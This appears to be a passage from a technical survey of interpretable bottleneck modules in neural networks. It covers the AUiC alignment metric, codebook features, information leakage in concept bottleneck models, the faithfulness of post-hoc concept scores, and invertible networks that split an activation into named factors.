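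AUiC = (2/K) ∫ Σₖ 1[mIoUₖ ≥ ξ] dξ, with ξ running from 0.5 to 1.

The bracket equals 1 when the condition holds and 0 when it doesn't. A channel with an mIoU of 0.7 counts as 1 while ξ goes from 0.5 to 0.7 and as 0 after that, so it adds 0.2 to the integral. A channel below 0.5 adds nothing. The AUiC is therefore just an average over channels:

AUiC = (1/K) Σₖ max(0, 2(mIoUₖ − 0.5)).

Four channels with mIoUs of 0.5, 0.6, 0.7 and 0.9 contribute 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, which gives an AUiC of 0.35.

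An mIoU near 0.5 is weak evidence that a channel detects a concept. A channel that never exceeds its threshold has no overlap with the concept, but its second ratio equals the share of pixels outside the concept. If wheels cover 1% of the pixels, such a channel gets an mIoU of 0.495 for "wheel".

Some of the supervised channels did only slightly better than this. The channel trained on hair reached 0.55 for "hair" and 0.57 for "person", so the procedure would label it "person". The channel trained on wood reached 0.53 for "wood". These two channels contribute 0.14 and 0.06 to the average, on a scale where a perfect detector contributes 1.

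The measure builds on Network Dissection, in which Bau and colleagues matched single units of image networks with marked concepts. They gave each unit a threshold that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and counted the unit as a detector if its IoU was above 0.04. They found fewer matches as they gradually rotated a layer's axes toward random directions, so individual units are more meaningful than arbitrary combinations of them.

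Losch and colleagues object that 0.04 is a very low bar, and that the fixed 0.5% rule fails for channels whose output is always 0 or 1, because it can set the threshold at 1, which these channels never exceed. For one unsupervised layer, Network Dissection with its default settings matched 4 of 25 channels to a concept, while the AUiC procedure matched 20.

The AUiC also favors narrow layers because it is an average. Suppose 40 channels in a layer of 4,096 have an mIoU of 0.9 and the rest have 0.5. The AUiC is then below 0.01, even though the layer contains 40 excellent detectors that a person could interpret. A layer with only those 40 channels would score 0.8.

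### Accuracy and alignment on street scenes

Losch and colleagues inserted each kind of layer at three places in PSPNet: after the third stage, after the fourth stage, and after the pyramid module, which pools information from across the picture. In the table, "2 × 50" means two blocks of 50 channels. A channel counts as active if it won at least once on the validation pictures.

| Place (host channels) | Inserted layer | Active channels | Segmentation score |
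|---|---|---|---|
| None | Original host | all | 77.6 |
| Stage 3 (512) | Supervised, 70 | – | 76.4 |
| | Unsupervised, 2 × 50 | 33 | 71.7 |
| | Unsupervised, 4 × 50 | 60 | 73.3 |
| Stage 4 (1,024) | Supervised, 70 | – | 77.4 |
| | Unsupervised, 1 × 50 | 18 | 72.4 |
| | Unsupervised, 2 × 10 | 16 | 75.0 |
| | Unsupervised, 2 × 50 | 14 | 75.5 |
| Pyramid (4,096) | Supervised, 70 | – | 74.7 |
| | Unsupervised, 1 × 50 | 40 | 77.5 |
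| | Unsupervised, 2 × 10 | 19 | 75.4 |
| | Unsupervised, 2 × 50 | 31 | 75.6 |

The best layers at stage 4 and at the pyramid each came within 0.2 points of the original. At the pyramid, one block of 50 channels did better than two, even though two blocks can represent everything that one can. Differences of about two points may therefore partly reflect luck in training.

Losch's group has reported different figures for how far the channels can be reduced. *Semantic Bottleneck Layers*, a short early version of the work by Losch, Fritz and Schiele, reports a reduction from 4,096 channels to 30, but the layer plotted there has 36. The full journal paper reports a reduction to 20, which matches the layer with two blocks of ten. The group says this does not impair performance, though that layer scores 2.2 points below the original.

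They repeated the experiment with a stronger network, MS-OCRNet. It scored 79.6 without a bottleneck, between 77.3 and 78.2 with a supervised one, and up to 78.0 with an unsupervised one.

They measured alignment on both networks with three sets of labeled concepts: the 19 Cityscapes classes, 40 object parts that they labeled in 100 Cityscapes pictures, and the 729 concepts of Broden, the collection used for Network Dissection. On Broden, the supervised layers raised the AUiC from under 0.05 to as much as 0.2 late in the network. On the Cityscapes classes, the unsupervised layers raised it from 0.05 to nearly 0.6 at stage 4, and from 0.1 to 0.6 at the last location. At stage 3, only the supervised layers improved it. For object parts, the early version reports that supervised layers raised it from under 0.1 to over 0.3 at stage 4 and the pyramid, but that test used only 11 pictures.

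The high figure at stage 4 came with lower accuracy. Losch and colleagues chose the single block of 50 channels for that stage's alignment test, and it scored 5.2 points below the original PSPNet and 3.7 points below the original MS-OCRNet.

The unsupervised channels also match less informative concepts. Those shown for MS-OCRNet respond to roads, buildings, people and riders, which are close to the answers the network has to give. An active "road" channel explains little about how the network recognized a road. Losch's group kept whole objects out of the supervised list for much the same reason. The supervised channels match their concepts less closely, but "wheel" and "windshield" would better explain why the network answered "car".

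Losch and colleagues also measured how much a channel's match depends on the exact threshold. The unsupervised layers scored about 0.94 on this measure of stability, where 1 is best, while the original and supervised layers scored at most 0.1. This advantage comes from the design, because a channel that outputs only 0 or 1 marks the same pixels at every threshold between 0 and 1.

### Replacing an activation with a sum of codes

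A few dozen channels may be enough for street scenes, but a language model has to distinguish many more things. Tamkin, Taufeeque and Goodman (2023), in *Codebook Features*, let the network choose from a much larger set. Their module contains a codebook, which is a learned list of vectors called codes, usually 10,000 of them. The module computes the cosine of the angle between the activation and every code, selects the k codes with the highest cosines, and passes on their sum:

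T(a) = Σ cᵢ, summed over the k selected codes.

Suppose k is 2 and the codebook contains (1, 0), (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 1). The activation (3, 1) has cosines of 0.95, 0.82 and 0.32 with these codes, so the suffix receives (1, 0) + (0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 0.8). The activation (6, 2) produces the same result because the cosine doesn't depend on length. A code is either present or absent, whereas the entries of a sparse autoencoder can be active to different degrees.

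This severely restricts how much information can pass through. Eight codes chosen from 10,000 can transmit about 91 bits, while a vector of 1,024 numbers stored at four bits each can transmit 4,096 bits.

Tamkin and colleagues insert codebooks in every layer of a transformer, on the attention heads, the feedforward blocks, or both. Attention heads move information between positions in the text, while feedforward blocks process each position separately. Each codebook acts just before its component adds to the running sum that passes through the network. If only the attention heads have codebooks, the feedforward blocks still add unrestricted vectors, so a person can read only part of the computation.

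**Passing gradients through the choice.** Selecting codes raises the same problem as a hard choice between channels. Changing the activation from (3, 1) to (3, 1.1) selects the same two codes, so the output doesn't change and the true derivative is zero. Tamkin and colleagues therefore use the straight-through estimator. Training adjusts only the codes that the module selected. In the usual form of this technique, the error signal also passes to earlier layers as if the module had left the activation unchanged. This signal is approximate, but it doesn't shrink the way softmax derivatives do at low temperatures.

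Cosine similarity ignores length, so codes can grow during training and make it unstable. To prevent this, a second term in the training objective keeps the sum of the selected codes close to the original activation. This term adjusts only the codes, because Tamkin and colleagues found that letting it change the activations too damaged the network.

To measure how much codebooks reduce accuracy, they finetuned a 24-layer language model with 410 million parameters on Wikipedia articles, with and without codebooks, and compared how often it correctly predicted the next token (a word or piece of a word).

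| Language model | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| 410 million parameters, no codebooks | 50.52 |
| Attention codebooks, k = 64 | 48.44 |
| Attention codebooks, k = 8 | 46.68 |
| Feedforward codebooks, k = 100 | 42.47 |
| Feedforward, split into 16 parts with k = 64 each | 48.46 |
| 160 million parameters, no codebooks | 46.75 |

The version with eight codes per attention head, which Tamkin and colleagues went on to study, is about as accurate as an ordinary model less than half its size. Codebooks also slow text generation. The 410-million-parameter model generated 14.8 tokens per second without them and 7.2 with them, even using a fast method for finding the closest codes.

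About a third of the accuracy depends on retraining the host. In a separate comparison, the Wikipedia model reached 46.16% accuracy when the host and codes were trained together, but 31.22% when the host stayed frozen. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that they are therefore interpreting a new network.

One test of codes against known concepts used a small transformer trained on sequences from an artificial machine with 100 numbered states, each of which can lead to ten others. The transformer reads one digit at a time, so it has to work out the state from two digits. Codebooks with k = 1 were then added to its attention heads and feedforward blocks. In the last three of its four feedforward layers, some codes became active only on the second digit of a particular state. These codes identified their states with an average precision of 97.1%, against 70.5% for the best single neuron at the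 same recall.

Tamkin and colleagues then replaced the active codes in the feedforward layers with those for a different state. Across 500 random changes of state, the network's predictions shifted toward what should follow the new state. When the replacement codes were specific to both a state and the digit after it, the predictions became almost identical to those for the new state. This is strong evidence that the network uses these codes as their labels suggest. But this version of the network generated valid transitions only 63.65% of the time, compared with 96.77% before the codebooks were added, so the evidence applies to a network that performs much worse than the original.

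For the language models, they looked for codes that were active on more than half the tokens of some text, and kept those that seemed to track its topic. They then switched these codes on while the model wrote. In the Wikipedia model, the share of texts that mentioned football rose from 7.5% to 47.5% when they replaced one of the eight codes in each affected head with the football code, and to 95.0% when they replaced all eight. For songs, the share rose from 20.0% to 32.5% with one code replaced and to 85.0% with all eight.

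Whether a text counted as being about a topic depended on a list of words. Words such as "player" and "league" indicated football, and a children's story that mentioned a "fireman" could count as being about fire. The results show that the codes influence vocabulary, but are weaker evidence that each code stands for a whole topic. Replacing all eight codes also removes everything else the head would have contributed, and Tamkin and colleagues note that the steered stories are often incoherent.

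Most codes in the one-layer models had an understandable meaning, but many in larger models did not. A code may also activate near the relevant word rather than on it. For example, one code for fighting was active on "the" but not on the neighboring word "quarrel".

### Why alignment doesn't show use

Computing the AUiC requires the channel's output and the marked pictures, but not the suffix. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network uses the concept, just as a successful linear probe doesn't. Two networks with the same prefix and bottleneck have the same AUiC, even if one recognizes cars by their wheels and the other by their windshields.

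The earlier interventions by Losch and colleagues tested the suffix directly. After stage 4, removing the positive evidence for car parts cut the overlap for trucks from 81.1 to 5.6, even though the intervention left the trucks' own "wheel" and "windshield" channels in place. Explaining the answer "truck" by those channels would therefore miss most of what the suffix depended on, even if they matched truck parts perfectly.

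The scores are still useful for suggesting explanations. In a group of errors where the network mistook construction beacons for people, the score for "skin" was more than four standard deviations above its average, probably because of the beacons' color. The score for "foot" was also unusually high. To find out which score caused the mistake, one would have to lower each in turn and rerun the suffix.

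A simpler suffix makes such questions easier to answer. Marcos designed one for rating how scenic a landscape is. The network first estimates the probability that each of 102 attributes is present, then combines the attributes in small groups. A group's score is a weighted geometric mean of its attributes' probabilities, so it falls to zero if any attribute in the group is absent. If a group gives equal weight to "road" and "trees", with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, its score is √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. The rating is a weighted sum of the few groups that contribute most. A person can therefore follow how each attribute affects the rating and how that effect depends on the other attributes.

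When Tamkin and colleagues changed the state codes in only one feedforward layer, the network's predictions shifted much less than when they changed the codes in all the feedforward layers. The layers apparently held copies of the same information, so a small effect from editing one layer doesn't mean that the network ignores the concept.

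## Whether a concept score means what its label says

A score labeled "red" may fail to track redness. Even a score that tracks redness correctly may leak other information.

Suppose a network sorts pictures of fruit into cherries, strawberries, lemons and bananas, all equally common, and its bottleneck has a single concept, "red". The true label is 1 for cherries and strawberries and 0 for lemons and bananas, so a classifier given only this label gets at most half the pictures right. But the score can take any value between 0 and 1. If training produces scores of 0.95 for cherries, 0.85 for strawberries, 0.15 for lemons and 0.05 for bananas, the suffix can identify all four fruits. Every score is still on the correct side of 0.5, so the module makes no errors when tested on detecting red.

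Leakage also makes edits unreliable. A strawberry is red, so a person might correct its "red" score from 0.85 to 1. This moves the score closer to a cherry's, and the model then misclassifies a strawberry it had classified correctly.

The size of a leak can be expressed as mutual information, the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. In the example, the true label reveals one bit about the fruit and the score reveals two. Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, describes task leakage as the case where

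I(Ĉ; Y) > I(C; Y),

with Ĉ for the score, C for the true concept label and Y for the answer. Inter-concept leakage is the same inequality with another concept in place of Y, for example if the "red" score also revealed whether the fruit has a stalk.

### How researchers found leakage

In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021) exposed leakage by shrinking the bottleneck to one concept. Their models graded the severity of osteoarthritis in knee X-rays, using one of ten clinical concepts at a time. They compared three training methods. Joint training fits the concepts and the answer together. Sequential training fits the concepts first, then trains the suffix on the predicted scores. Independent training gives the suffix the true concept labels instead.

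With joint training on a single concept, the typical error in the grade was between 0.44 and 0.50 for every concept, almost as low as the 0.42 with all ten together. A suffix that received the true value of the same concept had an error between 0.59 and 0.80, so the predicted scores must have carried information about the grade that the concepts themselves lack.

Sequential training also beat the true concept in nine of the ten cases, by 0.02 to 0.09. Margeloiu and colleagues treated these results as similar, but *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) found that sequential training leaks too. This matters for inserted modules because the modules from Losch's group and post-hoc bottlenecks are also trained sequentially, with the concepts fit first and the later layers then trained on the scores.

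Mahinpei and colleagues replaced human concepts with random ones. Each concept was a random cut through the data, with the label 1 on one side and 0 on the other. They trained one model to predict these labels and another to solve the task from the predictions. The second model did better the more random concepts they used. It always did better with soft scores, which can take any value between 0 and 1, than with hard scores, which are rounded to 0 or 1. But it also improved with hard scores as concepts were added, because enough arbitrary yes-or-no answers can narrow down what the input is. Sun, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models*, also point out that hard bottlenecks can leak information through concepts irrelevant to the task.

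Margeloiu and colleagues also computed saliency maps, which estimate how much each part of a picture affects a score. For bird photographs, the "wing pattern" score depended on the whole bird, and the "leg color" score did not depend on the leg. This happened with both independent and joint training. They caution that saliency methods may not suit concept bottlenecks. The labels may also explain these results. *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) points out that every photograph of a species in this dataset has the same concept labels, so a label can describe a leg that the photograph doesn't show. Training on such labels encourages a network to recognize the species and infer the leg color from it.

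Margeloiu and colleagues thought independent training might be the only reliable option. It prevents the suffix from learning to use small differences between scores, but it usually lowers accuracy. In 2022, Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez proposed keeping the concepts hard and adding a side channel for whatever information they lack. Havasi and colleagues' model also predicts the concepts one after another, so each prediction can depend on the earlier ones (Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*). Sun and colleagues object that the side channel makes the model harder to interpret and weakens the effect of edits.

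Later work tries to measure leakage. One set of metrics, called impurity, estimates how much excess information the scores carry about other concepts. Makonnen and colleagues base their measure on mutual information, which can only be estimated because the scores are continuous and there may be many of them.

### Accurate answers from meaningless concepts

Mahinpei's random cuts suggest that a network can be accurate whatever its concepts mean. For a linear head, the proof takes one line. Suppose a host computes its class scores as Wa from an activation a with d numbers. A builder inserts d "concepts" with the scores c = Ma, where M is a matrix of random numbers. Such a matrix almost always has an inverse, so the builder can replace the head W with WM⁻¹. The new class scores are

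WM⁻¹c = WM⁻¹Ma = Wa,

and every prediction stays the same.

In the two-unit host from earlier, the head recognizes cars by the wheel direction (0.6, 0.8), so the activation (1.4, 0.2) gets a "car" score of 1. If the rows of M are (2, 1) and (1, 1), the concept scores are 3.0 and 1.6. The new head, with weights −0.2 and 1.0, then gives −0.6 + 1.6 = 1, as before. If the builder had named the two concepts "thorns" and "whiskers", the explanation would be that whiskers raised the "car" score.

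If there are fewer concepts than dimensions, M has no inverse. A head V acting on the scores computes VMa. This equals Wa for every activation a only if each row of W is a weighted sum of the rows of M. Random rows rarely satisfy this condition, so a short list of random concepts can reduce accuracy.

However, the activations that a host actually produces may occupy only some of the available dimensions. Suppose the third number in a three-dimensional activation is always the sum of the first two. Two random scores are then enough to recover all three numbers. Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026), in *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, prove the general case. If the activations lie in a flat subspace of m dimensions, they can be written as a = Uz, where z has m numbers. Then n random scores recover them exactly whenever n is at least m:

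a = U(MU)†c,

where † again marks the pseudo-inverse. The head WU(MU)† then reproduces the host's predictions. The proof assumes that the host's own head is linear and that any function applied to the scores is reversible.

Real activations are more likely to lie near a curved surface. Schmalwasser and colleagues cite a theorem that random projections approximately preserve the distances between points on such a surface. To keep distances within a fraction ε of their original values, the number of projections must grow in proportion to m/ε², but only logarithmically with d. This number can still be large, since 1/ε² is 100 when ε is 0.1. Recovering the activations may also require a nonlinear head. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that random concepts do well, but doesn't guarantee it for a list of a hundred concepts.

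To test this, they froze a set of random directions and trained only a linear head on the resulting scores, with a penalty that encourages few nonzero weights. As they added directions, accuracy approached that of the classifier without a bottleneck, and a linear decoder rebuilt the activations with less error. Both results held on bird photographs, CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a synthetic dataset. Post-hoc bottlenecks with named concepts from Broden, ConceptNet or GPT-3 did only marginally better than the same number of random directions.

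Requiring sparse weights weakens the argument somewhat, because even if each row of W has few nonzero weights, the rows of WM⁻¹ usually have many. If a head is limited to a few concepts per class, high accuracy is therefore some evidence that the directions suit the task. But it isn't evidence that the names are correct, because swapping the names "thorns" and "whiskers" changes neither the accuracy nor the number of nonzero weights.

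### Concepts learned from a different dataset

Checking that concept scores match their names requires comparing them with true concept labels. Schmalwasser and colleagues call a module's reading step faithful if its average error against the true labels is as low as possible on the task's data. They write that post-hoc bottlenecks can fall short of this because the builder may learn the concepts from a different dataset or from faulty labels.

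To measure both problems, they used Elements, a synthetic dataset of objects that each have a shape, a color and a texture, such as a red striped square. The host had learned to identify objects in pictures containing several objects, and the new task was to classify pictures of one object into 36 classes. They trained a head on the concept scores in the usual way, then replaced it with one that applies the true rule, so that "red", "striped" and "square" give "red striped square". If the concept scores are right, the true rule should give the right answers.

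| How the module learned its concepts | Concept accuracy (%) | Task accuracy, trained head (%) | Task accuracy, true rule (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task images, true labels | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 70 | 100 | 99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 89 | 100 | 85 |
| Visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 77 | 100 | 21 |
| Task images, 25% of labels wrong at random | 98 | 100 | 98 |
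| Task images, labels from CLIP | 56 | 99 | 54 |
| Task images, labels from DINOv3 | 58 | 100 | 78 |
| Task images, labels from Grounding DINO | 85 | 100 | 4 |

The trained head was almost perfect in every row, so its accuracy did not show any of the differences between rows. The module that learned from visually different images detected its concepts with 98% accuracy on new images of that kind, and a builder who tested it only on those images would have been reassured. On the task images its concept accuracy was 77%, and the true rule then gave the right answer only 21% of the time.

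Errors of this kind arise even when people agree on what "striped" means, because stripes in one dataset look different from stripes in the other. The statistical term is covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change while the correct label for any given input stays the same. Schmalwasser and colleagues apply a known bound on the resulting error:

E(task) ≤ E(concept data) + ½D + Ω + λ.

Each E is the average absolute error of the scores on one dataset. D measures how easily a classifier can distinguish the two datasets using the host's activations, and Ω accounts for the limited number of examples. λ is the lowest combined error on both datasets that any single reading step of the chosen type could achieve.

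To estimate D, they train a simple classifier to separate the datasets and compute 2(1 − 2ε), where ε is its error rate. If the classifier does no better than chance, ε is 0.5 and D is zero. If it is wrong 10% of the time, D is 1.6 and the bound allows an extra error of 0.8. Scores between 0 and 1 can't be off by more than 1, so a bound of 0.8 is too loose to predict the actual error.

D is more useful for comparing concept datasets. Across pairs of datasets, the correlation between D and the measured loss of accuracy was above 0.9 on Elements. It was above 0.85 for comparisons of bird photographs with Broden, after matching labels such as "bill" and "beak". Pairing a dataset with itself gives values near zero on both measures, which may account for part of the Elements result. Even so, D is practical because it requires no concept labels for the task images.

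The comparison relies on ignoring λ. Schmalwasser and colleagues justify this by assuming that each concept has the same definition in both datasets. But a small λ also requires that one reading step, usually a linear direction, works for both datasets. If the host represents stripes on wallpaper and stripes on a small square along different directions, λ can be large even though the definition is the same, and D doesn't detect this.

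### Labels from a vision-language model

Builders can avoid the shift by having a model such as CLIP label the task images, but the labels then contain that model's mistakes. How much harm these do depends on whether they follow a pattern. Let c̃ be the label that the model supplies, c* the true label and aⱼ the jth number in the activation. Schmalwasser and colleagues show that the module learns the same concept direction as it would from true labels if

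average of (c̃ − c*) aⱼ = 0 for every j.

In other words, the errors must not vary with anything the host represents. This condition fails if the labeling model labels a boat as present whenever there is water, because the host represents water too. The module then learns a "boat" direction that partly means "water". The derivation applies to a linear reading step with a standard loss function, and assumes that training finds the best fit without a penalty on the weights.

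Labels flipped at random don't quite meet the condition, because the errors still depend on the concept. If a quarter of the labels are wrong, images with the concept have an average label of 0.75 and images without it have 0.25. But this only moves the averages toward 0.5. A least-squares fit would give a direction half as long that points the same way, and 0.5 would still be the right threshold. This probably explains why the module with 25% random errors reached 98% concept accuracy.

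The other labels had systematic errors. Labels from Grounding DINO, a model that finds objects matching a phrase, led to 85% concept accuracy but only 4% task accuracy under the true rule, compared with about 3% for guessing. Schmalwasser and colleagues report that Grounding DINO often missed concepts that were present. Any one object lacks most of the listed shapes, colors and textures, so a module can be right about most concepts by predicting that they are absent.

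One proposed way to choose between labeling models is to compare the average correlation between their label errors and the activations, where lower is better. On Elements, this was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3. Grounding DINO therefore scored best, although it did far worse than the others under the true rule. The differences between the scores are tiny, and the measure leaves out the size of the errors, which also matters according to the theory. Computing it requires true concept labels, and a builder who has those can measure the errors directly.

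Elements is also unusually hard for these models because it consists of geometric shapes on white backgrounds, while Grounding DINO was trained on natural images. On the bird photographs, all three models again made errors that correlated with the host's activations, but this doesn't show how much the errors changed the concepts a module learned.

### Why removing leakage doesn't correct the scores

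Leakage is extra information in a score, while covariate shift and faulty labels make the score an inaccurate measure of its concept. If the "boat" score responds to water, rounding it removes some of the extra information, but an empty lake still gets a 1 for "boat".

The true-rule experiments separate the two problems. The head in these experiments was not trained on the concept scores, so it could not learn to exploit small differences between them, yet it still gave wrong answers. Schmalwasser and colleagues also measured leakage with NICC, where lower values mean less leakage. With trained heads, NICC was 0.56 for the module that learned perfect concepts from task images and 0.41 for the one that learned from visually different images. Choosing the module with less leakage would therefore mean choosing the one with worse concepts.

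### The case for keeping some leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to eliminate leakage is a mistake when the list of concepts is incomplete, as most lists are. If the list leaves out scales, a network that uses only the listed concepts will have trouble recognizing reptiles. The missing information is I(Y; X | C), which is what the input X reveals about the answer Y once the concepts C are known. A model without leakage can't use this information or explain the part of the decision that depends on it, so on this view eliminating leakage lowers accuracy without any benefit.

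Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign when the unnamed part of the representation contains the information that the concepts lack, and the information about each concept stays in the part that an edit changes. To encourage this, the builder adds an intervention loss to the training objective. This loss penalizes wrong answers after the builder replaces all the concept scores with their true labels and leaves the unnamed numbers unchanged, which trains the suffix to respond to corrected concepts.

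The main example is a bird classifier with only 22 of the usual 112 concepts. Its hybrid bottleneck also had 500 unnamed numbers, which left ample room for leakage. With a strong intervention loss, the hybrid reached 73.3% accuracy, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck without the unnamed numbers. The two models detected the concepts about equally well, and the hybrid was more accurate on average across different numbers of corrected concepts. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga then listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model. The two models' lists shared 4.3 entries on average, close to the 4.5 shared by two independently trained bottlenecks with different random starting points. Without the intervention loss, the hybrid shared only 2.0 with the independent model.

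These results refute the claim that leakage always makes edits useless, but they are less convincing about explanations. A list of the five largest weights ignores the other 517 inputs, whose small contributions can add up to more than those five. The leaky model's 26-point advantage must come from information outside the true concepts, so a person who reads only the named scores will often miss what decided the answer. Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that such explanations are partial, but replies that the stricter model's are no more complete.

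A proof shows that minimizing the intervention loss preserves the information missing from the concepts, but it assumes, without proving, that edits already replace everything the network represents about a concept. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that training tends to produce this arrangement because it's simpler than the alternatives. In one experiment that indirectly supports this, a network trained with the intervention loss, but never to predict concepts, still improved when a person set 22 chosen units to the true concept labels.

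That experiment also shows that a successful edit reveals little about what a score means. In the same network, an image with a concept had a higher value on the chosen unit than an image without it only 81% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The suffix had learned to use a correct value supplied by a person, but that doesn't show that the value the network computes by itself measures the labeled concept.

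### Residual variables that respond to edits

In a hybrid bottleneck, correcting a concept leaves the unnamed numbers unchanged, so they may still contain the mistake. Marcou, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models*, link the two. For each input, their model predicts a joint normal distribution over the concepts and a set of unnamed residual variables, including how strongly each pair varies together. When a person corrects the concepts, the model updates the residual variables by the usual rule for normal distributions:

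new mean of r = μᵣ + Σᵣ꜀ Σ꜀꜀⁻¹ (z − μ꜀).

Here μᵣ and μ꜀ are the predicted means of the residual variables and the concepts, z holds the corrected concept values, Σ꜀꜀ is the covariance among the concepts, and Σᵣ꜀ is the covariance between residual variables and concepts. Suppose a concept has a predicted mean of −1 and a variance of 1, and its covariance with one residual variable is 0.6. If a person corrects the concept to 2, the mean of the residual variable rises by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8. The model then uses random sampling to convert each variable to 0 or 1 and passes them all to a linear head.

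Marcou and colleagues tested the design on shortened lists of concepts, using 22 of the 112 bird concepts and 9 of the 85 concepts for a dataset of 50 animal classes. The table gives accuracy before any corrections.

| Accuracy (%) | Birds, 22 concepts | Animals, 9 concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 64.8 | 92.5 |
| Linear head on true concept labels | 84.9 | 76.2 |
| Hard concept bottleneck | 47.9 | 68.2 |
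| Same design without residual variables | 49.0 | 68.4 |
| With 20 residual variables | 68.2 | 91.8 |

Correcting all the bird concepts raised accuracy above 90%, higher than a linear head can reach using only the true concept labels. When Marcou and colleagues increased the number of residual variables to 500, correcting concepts hardly changed accuracy unless they used the intervention loss. With that loss, the model responded to corrections much as it did with 20 residual variables.

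The link to the residual variables may contribute less than the intervention loss. Marcou and colleagues acknowledge that the update has little effect if the model predicts only weak covariances for a given input, even when concepts and residual variables vary together across the dataset. Their main experiments vary the intervention loss and the number of residual variables but never switch off the link, so they don't measure its separate effect. The residual variables are also unnamed, and nobody yet knows what they encode. On the animals, the model that uses them is almost 16 points more accurate than a linear head given the true values of the nine concepts.

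### Checks before trusting the labels

A user can start by replacing the concept vectors with the same number of random directions, then retraining the later layers in the same way and with the same limit on nonzero weights. If accuracy barely changes, the original accuracy is not evidence that the concept vectors are better than random ones. If accuracy drops, the concept vectors suit the task better than random directions, but the user still needs to test whether their labels are correct.

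To check a concept score, the user needs true concept labels on images or texts from the actual task, kept out of training. Accuracy can be high even if the module never detects a rare concept, so it's better to report how many real instances the module finds and how many of its detections are correct. The same labels can reveal leakage. Among inputs that all have the label "red", the user can test whether the score still predicts the class, as it does for cherries and strawberries. Such a result may not be leakage, because cherries may really be redder than strawberries, in which case the yes-or-no label is too coarse. Rounding the scores and measuring the loss of accuracy shows how much the suffix depends on these finer differences.

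Interventions then test whether the suffix uses the concepts as their names suggest. Setting scores to their true values should improve the answers. Changing one concept should mainly affect the classes for which it matters, and affect them more than an equally large change in a random direction would. Where a simple rule connects concepts to answers, as in Elements, applying it to the predicted scores is a stricter test, because a fixed rule cannot compensate for wrong scores as a trained head can.

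## Invertible modules that re-express an activation without loss

The invertible network of Esser and colleagues keeps the whole activation, unlike concept projections and narrow layers. Its map φ converts the activation into groups of numbers called factors, one for each named concept and a residual factor for the rest. This leaves the host's answers unchanged but does not guarantee what the factors mean, which depends on the training examples and on how flexible φ is.

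### Building a network that runs backwards

Most layers in a neural network can't run backwards because different inputs can produce the same output. Coupling layers avoid this by changing only half of the numbers at a time and using the other half to decide how. If h₁ and h₂ are the two halves of a vector, a coupling block computes

h̃₁ = h₁ · s₁(h₂) + t₁(h₂), then h̃₂ = h₂ · s₂(h̃₁) + t₂(h̃₁).

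The functions s and t are small neural networks that set a scale and a shift for each number. To reverse the block, one starts from the second equation. Since h̃₁ is known, so are its scale and shift, and

h₂ = (h̃₂ − t₂(h̃₁)) / s₂(h̃₁).

The first equation then gives h₁ in the same way. Inverting the module doesn't require inverting s or t, so these functions can be as complicated as needed, provided no scale is zero.

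Suppose an activation has two numbers, (1, 3), and the block keeps the first number and subtracts its square from the second. The output is (1, 2). Adding the square back gives (1, 3).

Esser and colleagues combine each coupling block with two other layers. One shifts and scales every number, and the other shuffles the numbers in a fixed random order so that later blocks split them differently. They stack 12 of these groups for activations of 64 numbers and six for activations of 2,048.

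### Learning factors from pairs of images

Training pushes the factors toward a standard normal distribution, in which every number has mean 0 and variance 1 and is independent of the others. Independence is meant to let a person change one factor without adjusting the rest. The normal distribution also makes it easy to draw new values for a factor and to move between two values without leaving the usual range.

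To give a factor its meaning, Esser and colleagues use pairs of images that share one concept, such as two animals of the same species. The two images should have similar values for that concept's factor and unrelated values for all the others. With a and b for the activations of the two images and F for the shared concept, the loss for one pair is

ℓ = ‖φ(a)‖² − log|det φ′(a)| + Σ ‖φ(b)ₖ‖² − log|det φ′(b)| + ‖φ(b)_F − σφ(a)_F‖² / (1 − σ²),

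where the sum runs over every factor k except F.

The first term pulls all of the first image's factors toward zero, the mean of the normal distribution. On its own, it would favor a map that shrinks everything to almost nothing. The second term prevents this by including the determinant of the matrix of derivatives, which measures how much φ expands or compresses the space around a. A map that shrinks a single number to a tenth of its size reduces the squared term by 99% but adds log 10, or about 2.3, to the loss. In a coupling block, the determinant is the product of the scales, so it is easy to compute.

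The third and fourth terms do the same for the second image, but leave out the shared factor. The last term penalizes the shared factor in the second image for differing from σ times its value in the first. Esser and colleagues set σ to 0.9, which allows for imperfect pairs. If the shared factor is a single number with the value 1 in the first image, the last term is 0 when the value in the second image is 0.9, about 4.3 when it is 0, and 19 when it is −1. An unshared factor with the value −1 adds only 1 to the loss.

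The published loss omits a factor of ½ before the squared terms. *Making Sense of CNNs* (Rombach, Esser and Ommer, 2020) includes it when reusing the method. Using the loss as published would give the factors a variance of ½ instead of 1. This wouldn't change which factors represent which concept, but values drawn from a standard normal distribution would spread 1.4 times as widely as the factors that φ produces.

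Pairs can also differ in one concept and share everything else, which reverses the requirements. This lets a user define a concept with two sketches, such as one of round curves and one of sharp angles. A style-transfer network redraws every training image in both styles, producing thousands of pairs that differ in roundness.

### Deciding how many dimensions a concept needs

Because φ can't add or remove dimensions, the builder has to divide the activation's numbers among the factors before training. Esser and colleagues base the division on how similar the host's activations are for images that share a concept. For each of the N positions in the activation, they compute the correlation between the two images across many pairs. The score s_F is the sum of these correlations, and concept F receives

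N_F = N · exp(s_F) / Σ exp(sₖ)

dimensions, rounded down. The residual factor gets the highest possible score, N.

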